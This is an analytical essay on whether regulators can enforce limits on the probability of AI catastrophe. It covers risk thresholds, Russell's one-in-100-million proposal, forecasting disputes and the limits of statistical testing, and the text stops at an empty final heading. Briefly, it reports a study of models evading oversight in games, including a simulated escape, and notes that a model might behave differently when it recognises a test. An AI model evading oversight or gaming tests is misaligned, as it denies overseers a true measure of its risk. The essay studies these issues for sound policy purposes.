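# Can regulators enforce probability thresholds for AI catastrophe that cannot be measured?

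## What a probability threshold for AI catastrophe is, and who has proposed one

A probability threshold for AI catastrophe is a government limit on the probability that an AI system will cause harm of a stated size within a stated period. Regulators already set such limits for nuclear reactors and passenger aircraft. Some AI researchers want the same for the most capable AI systems, because they think those systems could help terrorists acquire biological weapons, or could act against human direction in a way that nobody can stop (known as loss of control). The main objection is that no accepted method exists for estimating the probability, so even if the limit were law, a regulator might never be able to show that a developer had broken it.

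### Risk, capability and compute

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international product-safety standard and applies it to AI. A probability threshold sets the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity.

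Much of the AI literature calls a probability threshold a "risk threshold." *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than Y percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of economic damage. X is the severity of the harm and Y is the cap on the increase in its likelihood, and someone has to choose both values.

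AI companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds instead of probability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model at which the company must add safety measures, such as the ability to guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies built on such levels. Tests can give evidence that a model has an ability, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared, which tests of the model don't measure. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, not its output. OpenAI's 2023 policy confusingly used "risk thresholds" to mean levels of capability.

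Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is an even cruder measure. The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained on more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. A regulator can measure or forecast compute early in development, but it is only loosely related to harm. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it only as a first filter. They consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for decisions in theory, but find risk estimates "still highly unreliable". They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to inform their choice of capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think that regulators, rather than companies, are the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is too much.

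### What a usable threshold has to specify

"One in a million" is not yet a threshold. One in a million of what, over how long, and for whose system?

Most public numbers about AI catastrophe are values of "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people take "existential catastrophe" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The guesses run from 99.99% (Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher) to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs). Some of that spread may come from people counting different outcomes as catastrophes.

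A regulator also has to choose between capping the probability of a harm, such as extinction, and capping the probability of an event that might lead to it, such as loss of control. Koessler and colleagues point out that the likelihood of such events is usually easier to estimate, but that the limit is harder to set. Setting it requires a view on how often the event leads to the harm.

Then there is the period. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, as reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same article gives an estimate of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, with no end date. Only Hubinger's figure converts into an annual one. If the annual probability *p* stays constant, the probability over *T* years is

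1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>

and 10% over ten years comes to about 1.05% a year. An undated 10% could equally mean 1% a year for a decade or 0.1% a year for a century, and a regulator with an annual limit would treat those two cases very differently.

It is harder to choose a unit for the limit in AI than in older technologies. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Suppose a government limited the risk from each AI model to 1 in 100 million per year, and companies had fifty such models in service. The combined risk could then reach 1 in 2 million per year even if every company complied. A limit per developer has a milder form of the same problem. A worldwide limit avoids it, but no single company would break that limit by its own conduct. The government would have to divide the allowed risk among companies, and also among countries, because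 developers elsewhere add to the total.

Finally, the threshold can cover total risk or only the increase that AI causes. Terrorists sought biological weapons long before chatbots existed, so the increase is the natural measure for misuse. For loss of control of an AI system, the total and the increase are the same, because the risk doesn't exist without AI. But the increase from releasing a model also depends on which other models are available. If a rival's model already gives a terrorist the same help, releasing a second one adds little, and the rival can make the same argument about its own model. Two companies could each report an increase near zero even though their models together had added a great deal of risk.

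### Russell's one in 100 million

The best-known number comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, though he first proposed limits on behaviour. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before release, as the makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do. He conceded that "safe" was too ill-defined a requirement, and as a minimum he proposed "red lines" requiring proof that a system will not, for example, copy itself, break into other computers or divulge classified information. A regulator could at least recognise such behaviour when it happened.

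In December 2025, in a statement printed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), he asked companies for proof that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". He applied the same figure to extinction that month in pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reproduces the exchange, in which he said the human race would accept an extinction risk of something closer to 1 in 100 million per year and compared this with the background risk from asteroids.

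So the same number is used as a limit on two different harms, and it has two justifications. The difference between the harms matters. If one loss of control in ten ended in extinction, a limit of 1 in 100 million on loss of control would keep the probability of extinction from that cause to 1 in a billion.

The nuclear argument appears most fully in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). Russell reasons that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. It is hard to dispute that extinction calls for a stricter limit, since it is worse than a meltdown, but how much stricter is a judgment. If a meltdown would kill a thousand people, a chance of one in ten million per year means 0.0001 expected deaths a year. For the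 extinction of eight billion people to have the same expected toll, the limit would have to be about 1 in 80 trillion per year. By this crude standard, Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is lenient, since it allows 80 expected deaths a year.

The starting figure is also imprecise. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports Russell's figure for a meltdown as one in a million. According to Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the US limit for damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and one in a million is the limit for a large release of radioactivity. The asteroid argument rests on a different principle, that a technology should not expose humanity to a greater chance of extinction than nature already does, so it does not need any of these figures.

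The imprecision of Russell's limit matters less than one might expect if the published estimates of the risk are at all reliable. In the interview he calls today's AI systems "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". With a limit of 1 in 100 million, that implies an annual risk between 0.1% and 1%, roughly equivalent to a 10% chance of catastrophe spread over a century or a decade, respectively. Even if the limit were a thousand times looser, the lower of those values would exceed it by a factor of 100. But Russell also testified that he could not say where the widely quoted estimates come from, and that a scientifically reliable percentage is very difficult to produce, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He is confident about the limit, but a regulator would also need a reliable measurement of the risk to enforce it.

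Stuart Russell wants more than one threshold. Speaking to the broadcaster NDTV for *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". Each level would need its own harm, period and unit.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants every company building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, "the probability that we will lose control over it". He has not set a limit on that probability. The constant is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb and considered the chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", Tegmark says in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb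 tests*. His own estimate is about 90%. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, the numbers would create political pressure for safety rules.

Tegmark has also worked on one part of such a calculation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which he co-authored, estimates how often a weaker AI system succeeds in supervising a stronger one. The researchers had language models play games in which one side tries to evade the other's oversight, for example by hiding a flaw in computer code, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. From the ratings they calculated the chance that oversight succeeds when trusted models supervise slightly stronger ones, which then supervise stronger ones again. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first supervisor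 and the final system, the calculated chance of success was 51.7% in a debating game and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company.

Unlike most values of p(doom), these probabilities have a method behind them, but they are probabilities of winning a game. The researchers caution that role-playing an escape differs greatly from escaping, and a company would still need a way to estimate real-world probabilities from the game results.

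### SaferAI's scheme

*The Role of Risk Modeling*, most of whose co-authors work at the research organisation SaferAI, sets out the proposal that looks most like ordinary regulation. Developers would first build scenarios, each a causal chain from a source of danger to a harm. They would then estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is, allowing for dependence between its steps. For example, a group that manages to steal a model is probably also better than average at using it. Independent experts would audit the work. The regulator would then compare the result with a tolerance it had set beforehand, as part of deciding whether to certify the system for deployment.

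Touzet and colleagues offer this as one coherent option among several. They deliberately leave the tolerance to policymakers, since how much risk to accept is a political question. SaferAI's scheme therefore complements Russell's proposal by providing a procedure, which his number lacks. Both depend on a risk estimate good enough to compare with the limit.

### What the law asks for

In a passage that Koessler and colleagues quote, the EU AI Act says measures to manage systemic risks must be proportionate and must "take into consideration their severity and probability". The passage doesn't set a maximum probability.

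Below the level of the Act, the law relies on safety frameworks, documents in which a developer describes how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted two jurisdictions with rules that refer to these frameworks as of December 2025. In the EU, a developer can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. The Code also calls on signatories to model systemic risks, which is the first step of SaferAI's scheme. Neither group of researchers describes a duty involving a tolerance that the regulator fixes in advance, which is the step that would create a probability threshold.

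California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. This gives developers an odd incentive to avoid committing to a numerical risk tolerance, because a number gives the state something more definite to enforce than a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

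### What the companies have written

Stelling and colleagues, who are also at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on the group of criteria that covers whether it defines the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. The thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

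The criteria come from a risk management framework that SaferAI researchers helped write, so a low score partly reflects distance from SaferAI's own ideal. The scores also cover what companies have documented and may miss what they do in private. The Future of Life Institute's index, also from December 2025, used different graders and also gave low grades for safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the highest grade, a C+, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud failed.

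Stelling and colleagues argue that a company with no stated risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safety measures, and that outsiders then have trouble scrutinising the level or noticing when it rises. They also found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. Each company's most dangerous rival then sets the baseline, which could let standards weaken across the whole industry.

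## The argument that such a threshold cannot be enforced

A company can live with an unreliable risk estimate by treating it as one consideration among several. A regulator that wants to fine the company or block its model needs more than that. For the regulator, the unreliability becomes an argument about enforcement:

1. To enforce a limit, a regulator must be able to determine which side of it a developer is on, in a way that survives challenge.
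2. That requires an accepted method whose error is small compared with the distance to the limit.
3. No such method exists for AI catastrophe.

Therefore, regulators cannot enforce a limit on the probability of AI catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the threshold has to reject at least one of them. Premise 3 gets most of the attention, but most replies to the argument accept it, at least for now, and attack the other two. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk modelling for advanced AI as at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries, and finds no consensus on how to make the models comprehensive. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) goes further and calls the existing numbers guesses, because forecasters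 have neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory to work from.

### What enforcement involves

Enforcement, as used here, has five steps. The government publishes a standard that developers can know in advance. The regulator gathers evidence. Someone with authority decides whether the developer has met the standard. If it hasn't, the developer faces a sanction, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a model. Finally, the developer can ask a court to review the decision.

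A draft bill that Anthropic pitched to US lawmakers in October 2026 includes several of these steps but no probability. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The bill specifies how severe the harm must be, but the judge would still have to consider how likely it is when deciding whether a risk is "imminent". For example, the judge might have to decide whether a 1% chance that a model helps someone kill more than 50 people next month meets that standard.

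### How much error a regulator can tolerate

Regulators enforce limits with imperfect instruments all the time. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide published by the intergovernmental organisation for legal measurement, works through the case of a speed trap. The limit is 100 km/h, the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. For a normal distribution, 99.9% confidence corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations, so the police should issue tickets from

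100 / (1 − 3.09 × 0.02) ≈ 107 km/h.

The gap between 100 and 107 is called a guard band. It protects drivers from false accusations but lets some people who drove at 103 go unpunished.

A regulator can also put the guard band on the other side of the limit, and approve a product only if it measures better than required by a set margin. The margin is often two standard uncertainties, which keeps the chance of wrongly approving a borderline product to at most 2.3%. Without a guard band, a measurement at the limit gives about a 50% chance of a wrong decision. Where the regulator puts the guard band therefore determines whether the uncertainty disadvantages the public, as in the speeding case, or the manufacturer, as in the approval case.

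Premise 2 is therefore a reasonable demand, but whether a measurement meets it depends on the distinction the measurement has to make. The radar can tell 100 km/h from 150 very well even though it can't tell 100 from 101. The guide does assume that the quantity has an essentially unique true value. Speed has one, but it is less obvious that the probability of an AI catastrophe does.

### A limit of 1 in 10,000

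Suppose a government requires that a developer's systems have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and defines "catastrophe" carefully. It commissions estimates from several competent teams, and their answers range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10.

The estimates range from a thousand times below the limit to a thousand times above it. If the regulator assumes that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and wants to avoid false accusations, it can act only on an estimate of 1 in 10 or more. If it wants to avoid false approvals, it can approve only on an estimate of 1 in 10 million or less. For any estimate in between, it cannot tell whether the developer has exceeded the limit.

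Averaging the two extreme estimates doesn't make the regulator's finding defensible. Their ordinary mean is about 1 in 20, which is 500 times the limit. Their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is exactly the limit of 1 in 10,000. The developer's lawyers would ask why the regulator chose one average over the other.

These numbers are invented, but real forecasts also fall on both sides of such a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a late-2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting other events, gave 0.38%. If the annual risk is constant over the 78 years, these forecasts come to roughly 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 per year. Only the superforecasters' median complies with the limit, even though the two groups had spent months trying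 to persuade each other. Both groups were also forecasting the risk from AI as a whole, whereas a regulator would have to work out one developer's share.

| Step | What happens in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | Survives. The government can publish the limit, though a developer can't tell whether it complies. |
| Evidence | Survives in part. The regulator can collect test results, security audits and incident reports, but they don't settle the probability. |
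| Finding | Fails. Competent teams disagree about which side of the limit the developer is on. |
| Sanction | Survives only on paper. The law can provide for a fine, but no finding triggers it. |
| Review | Survives in part. A court can check how the regulator reached its decision, but has no better way to find the right answer. |

The regulator's finding of a breach fails because of where the limit is set as well as how widely the estimates vary. If Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is applied to the same estimates, even the most optimistic team's figure is ten times the limit, so the regulator can find a breach without knowing the probability to within a factor of a million. Uncertainty prevents enforcement when the limit falls inside the range of credible estimates, so a much stricter limit may be easier to enforce than a moderate one.

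This is a gap in the argument, but supporters of a threshold may not be comfortable relying on it. A single credible estimate of 1 in a billion would reopen the question, and the lowest quarter of superforecasters in the tournament gave figures close to zero. Developers would also presumably oppose a limit that they all break, since it would in practice be a ban.

A regulator could instead attach milder consequences to the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify the regulator or run extra evaluations. In the example, a rule requiring more testing whenever any approved team's estimate exceeds 1 in 10,000 would work, since nobody would have to decide which team is right. Errors would also matter far less, because a false alarm would make the developer do more testing rather than give up its product.

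### Enforcing the probability or enforcing the method

The government could repair the broken step by requiring developers to use a prescribed method and to get a figure below 1 in 10,000 from it. An inspector could then check whether the company followed the method, whether it reported its inputs honestly and what figure came out, so all five steps would work.

A government that requires companies to use a set method and get a figure below 1 in 10,000 is enforcing a procedure instead of a limit on the probability itself. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats catastrophic risk as something nobody can observe directly, and distinguishes the validity of a measure (whether it reflects the thing of interest) from its reliability (whether it gives consistent results). A regulator can enforce the procedure as long as the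 method is reliable, even if it isn't valid. If the method were simply to write down "1 in 20,000", it would be perfectly reliable, and every company would pass whatever its actual risk.

Procedural rules can still be the right choice. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that rules about outcomes work only if the government can assess those outcomes, and that rules prescribing a technology suit industries whose firms are similar and whose technology is stable. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong case for requiring firms to make their own plans for the hazards. AI development seems to meet neither condition.

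One of their examples is meat inspection. Inspectors have trouble detecting microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses, so in 1996 US regulators began requiring processors to identify the points where they could control contamination, set a limit at each one and keep records. An inspector can find a violation in a bad plan before anyone falls ill. But the inspector can also take samples, and a firm that ships contaminated meat has broken the rules however good its plan was. A regulator of AI catastrophe would lack this check on the outcome.

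*What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) shows what can happen when regulators rely on a weak check. The law limited emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars, and regulators checked compliance with a laboratory test. Volkswagen's software apparently recognised the test, and the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as people had assumed from the legal limits. The deception was discovered because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road, but no comparable test exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

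A safety test can fail even without cheating if it measures the wrong thing. The same article describes early American air bags, which met a safety standard that used crash-test dummies the size of an average man. The air bags killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents, and regulators later corrected the test by requiring dummies of different sizes.

So the government can bind companies with a rule that requires only a procedure, and the rule may make AI safer. Coglianese and Lazer point out that mandatory analysis can force firms to confront risks they would otherwise not bother to study, although they warn that firms may not carry out costly plans unless the regulator gives them reason to. But a passing result doesn't entitle the government to tell the public that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 unless the method tracks the probability well enough, and premise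 3 is that no available method does.

Current rules and proposals tend to focus on procedure. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a company's risk estimate can be a word such as "moderate", and the company must leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. US senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A regulator can show that a company was careless without anyone knowing the probability of disaster.

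### Other complaints about the same limit

Other objections are easily confused with this one. For example, someone who finds a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of human extinction monstrous thinks the government has set the limit too high, and would still object if the risk could be measured perfectly.

The cost of enforcement is a separate problem. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators would need a lot of effort and expertise to verify compliance, and might have to produce their own risk estimates. A bigger budget would solve that problem if a good method existed, but according to premise 3, none currently does.

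Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly on grounds of legitimacy. They hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that policymakers must be able to explain the probabilities they act on. Better estimates would help with this objection too, but a rule's legitimacy doesn't determine whether it can be enforced. An elected parliament could adopt the 1 in 10,000 limit after a referendum and still be unable to show that anyone had broken it, while a dictator's cap on computing power might be quite easy to enforce.

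In the best-known reply to their essay, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) objects that their principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a huge share of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, and he thinks a serious chance of catastrophe justifies precaution. This is a strong reply to the claim that governments should wait for reliable numbers, but it does not answer the argument that a probability threshold cannot be enforced. A government can take precautions without such a threshold by licensing developers, imposing security rules or banning some systems outright.

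### Which premise each reply denies

- **Conservative proxies** deny premise 2: a crude measure will do if its errors almost always overstate the risk.
- **Expert elicitation** denies premise 3: structured expert judgment is, or could become, an accepted method that is accurate enough.
- **Periodic recalibration** denies premise 2 as a condition for starting: the government can enforce a provisional figure and reduce its error over time.
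- **Making developers bear the uncertainty** denies premise 1: the regulator need only determine that the developer has failed to show that it is below the limit.

In the worked example, the last of these would let the regulator refuse every application, since no developer could rule out the estimate of 1 in 10. The limit would be enforceable, but it would work as a ban until the estimates improved.

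### Does the argument prove too much?

Governments already set probability limits that nobody can check by direct observation. Koessler and colleagues report that the American limit for failures that would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely is one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. If premise 2 required regulators to observe the probability directly, the argument would imply that this limit is unenforceable, along with any limit for AI. Most people would sooner reject the premise than accept that conclusion about aviation safety rules.

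But Premise 2 requires only an accepted method with a small enough error, and a calculation can qualify. Aircraft engineers can test components, count lesser failures and compare their predictions with the records of a large fleet. A defender of the argument can therefore accept that the aviation limit is enforceable and deny that AI has a comparable method.

The argument is harder to defend if regulators in older industries also mostly enforce procedures. Koessler and colleagues say that US nuclear regulators use their safety goals to judge whether plants need new general requirements. Inspectors can then check whether plants meet the requirements, rather than checking the probability itself. If that counts as enforcing a probability limit, AI regulators could do the same, and the argument fails unless it also applies to nuclear regulation. If it doesn't count, the argument may be sound,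 but then the nuclear industry, which people regard as tightly regulated, also lacks an enforceable probability limit.

The part of the objection that remains is that a method that is badly wrong about human extinction may not be corrected in time. By contrast, when a method for predicting equipment failures has serious flaws, the failures eventually expose them, usually soon enough to save most of the people who depend on the equipment.

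## What it means to say the probability cannot be measured

Some people who say that the probability of an AI catastrophe cannot be measured mean that an event that can happen only once has no probability. Others accept that it has one, at least in the sense of a reasonable degree of belief, but think that no method estimates it closely enough to compare with a limit. Premise 3 requires only the claim about methods, which is much easier to defend.

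Probabilities come from observed frequency, models of causes, or judgment. Observed frequency is the simplest source. An insurer, for example, looks at how often similar drivers crashed in the past. With a model of causes, people can calculate the probability of something nobody has seen, based on how the parts of a system behave. In judgment, a person weighs the available evidence and names a number.

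Many estimates mix these. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones, and they can extrapolate to large ones from the relationship between size and frequency. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin global agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe the probabilities given for AI catastrophe as guesses, treat asteroids as an exception among existential risks because an impact is a purely physical process.

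### The case that all three sources fail

To estimate a probability from frequencies, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no reference class is perfect. The choice of dataset might shift an estimate of a driver's risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. But for human extinction from AI, the proposed reference classes include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. It is hard to see what a forecaster could learn from any of these about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

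Causal models are no better, in their view, because there is no theory to build them from. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain, and then making further assumptions about the brain. Even if their estimate were right, they would still have no estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI.

The remaining basis for estimating the probability is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the reasons participants gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament were mostly speculation, with little quantitative modelling. In one scenario, for example, AI accidentally wipes out humanity while cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

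A forecaster without a model could still earn trust through a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record is almost no evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G would each have to make about a hundred million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that F outscored G under the logarithmic scoring rule. Under the Brier score, another standard scoring rule, they would each need about a trillion.

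Those figures depend heavily on the set-up, in which F and G forecast different events and G is as accurate as F on 99% of them. If both instead answered the same questions, and the examiner scored only those on which they disagreed, about a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule to catch a forecaster who never goes below 1%. But the number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the probability, so catching a forecaster who never goes below one in a million would take about ten million. The conclusion therefore still holds for a limit like Russell's 1 in 100 million.

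Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts run high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that scoring rules push unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. This argument is less convincing, because the forecast that scores best is also the right one to act on, given what the forecaster knows. For example, a forecaster who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report, and act on, about 0.5%.

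They deliberately omit reasons that forecasts might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict a technology must justify their numbers. A government that required developers to prove safety would have to examine those reasons.

### What forecasters and Bayesians say in reply

The blogger Scott Alexander had already defended probabilities for one-off events on practical grounds, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. His example is a skilled team of forecasters that gives a 17% chance that a president will face impeachment. Events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader who relied on the number would do better in the long run than one who guessed. If someone insists that the number isn't a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the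 same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him about the principle. They object that forecasts of AI extinction lack these properties, since nobody can check their calibration and good forecasters don't converge. For its study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

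Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about elections, but he thinks a number is still the clearest way to state a lightly held opinion. He adds that a probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone would give a 50% chance of heads to a coin they know is fair, and also to a coin they suspect is biased without knowing which way. In conversation, the listener can ask about the evidence. A regulator that wants to fine a company needs the evidence as well as the number, and a court would mostly be interested in the evidence.

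Another reply is that officials who refuse to state a probability still make decisions that depend on one. Suppose a regulator approves an AI system that brings society $10 billion a year in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. On a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits, the approval makes sense only if the annual probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor face this problem too. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected in the comments that this claim is hard to reconcile with such deep uncertainty about the risk. They also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

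This is a good reply to anyone who thinks governments can avoid probabilities altogether, but it gives a regulator no evidence against a developer. The 1 in 1,000 in the example is a break-even point calculated from the costs and benefits. Two officials who both refuse the approval could estimate the risk very differently.

Another commenter on the essay raised a problem that even perfect forecasters would face. For an asteroid, the useful figure is the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. A limit would therefore have to specify which safety measures the estimate assumes. Most public forecasts don't help, since a forecast of extinction by 2100 already allows for whatever governments do before then, including setting the limit.

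### What a clean record can prove

Testing might seem to offer a way around the disagreement. Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If the probability of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

which is the 95% upper bound on *p*. If *p* were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Three hundred clean trials, for example, give an upper bound of 1%.

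Showing that a system's failure rate is below one in a billion per hour requires running it for about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. To show in the same way that the risk from AI is below Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year, the world would have to go 300 million years without losing control of AI.

The record so far is shorter. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and four years of widely used chatbots without an AI catastrophe give an upper bound of about 53% per year. This bound assumes that the systems of 2026 are no more dangerous than those of 2022. The record provides no evidence about the probability of extinction, because nobody would be alive to observe a record that included it.

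Software engineers confronted this problem in the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Testing one copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing ten thousand copies at once would reduce that to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

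Butler and Finelli examined two shortcuts. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as engineers find and fix each bug, then extrapolate. For one experimental program, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the extrapolated rate was low enough. Each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. In practice, different programmers make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Without independence, engineers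 have to measure how often versions fail together, which requires about as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. An observer who starts with no view and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another *t* hours. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to give the program even odds of running for a billion more. An engineer who tests a program for a thousand hours and then expects it to run for a million must have more or less believed that it would before testing it.

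Evidence of a good development process can't establish a very low probability of failure either. If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and the observer started out ignorant about the method, the probability that the next system succeeds is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh system fails to meet its requirement. From its record alone, an AI company that had safely released ten models could claim at most an 11 in 12 chance that the next would be safe. It could probably claim less, because the formula assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

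One in a billion is still a meaningful number. Littlewood and Strigini note that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of a thousand aircraft would have about a 10% chance of a single failure in 30 years, which is a reasonable requirement. But nobody can demonstrate such reliability before the aircraft fly. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even the safety standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

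AI makes it easier to accumulate operating hours. Copies of a flight computer were expensive, whereas a company that ran a million copies of an AI model at once would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They found that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test set-up and the program that marks the answers are fully trustworthy.

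Those doubts are large for AI. A million copies in a simulation never meet a real terrorist or get a real chance to escape human control. The copies also share any flaw that only an unusual situation would trigger, so testing a million of them in similar situations provides much less evidence than a million independent trials. A model that can recognise a test might also behave differently in one, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

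### Certifying an AI system by sampling

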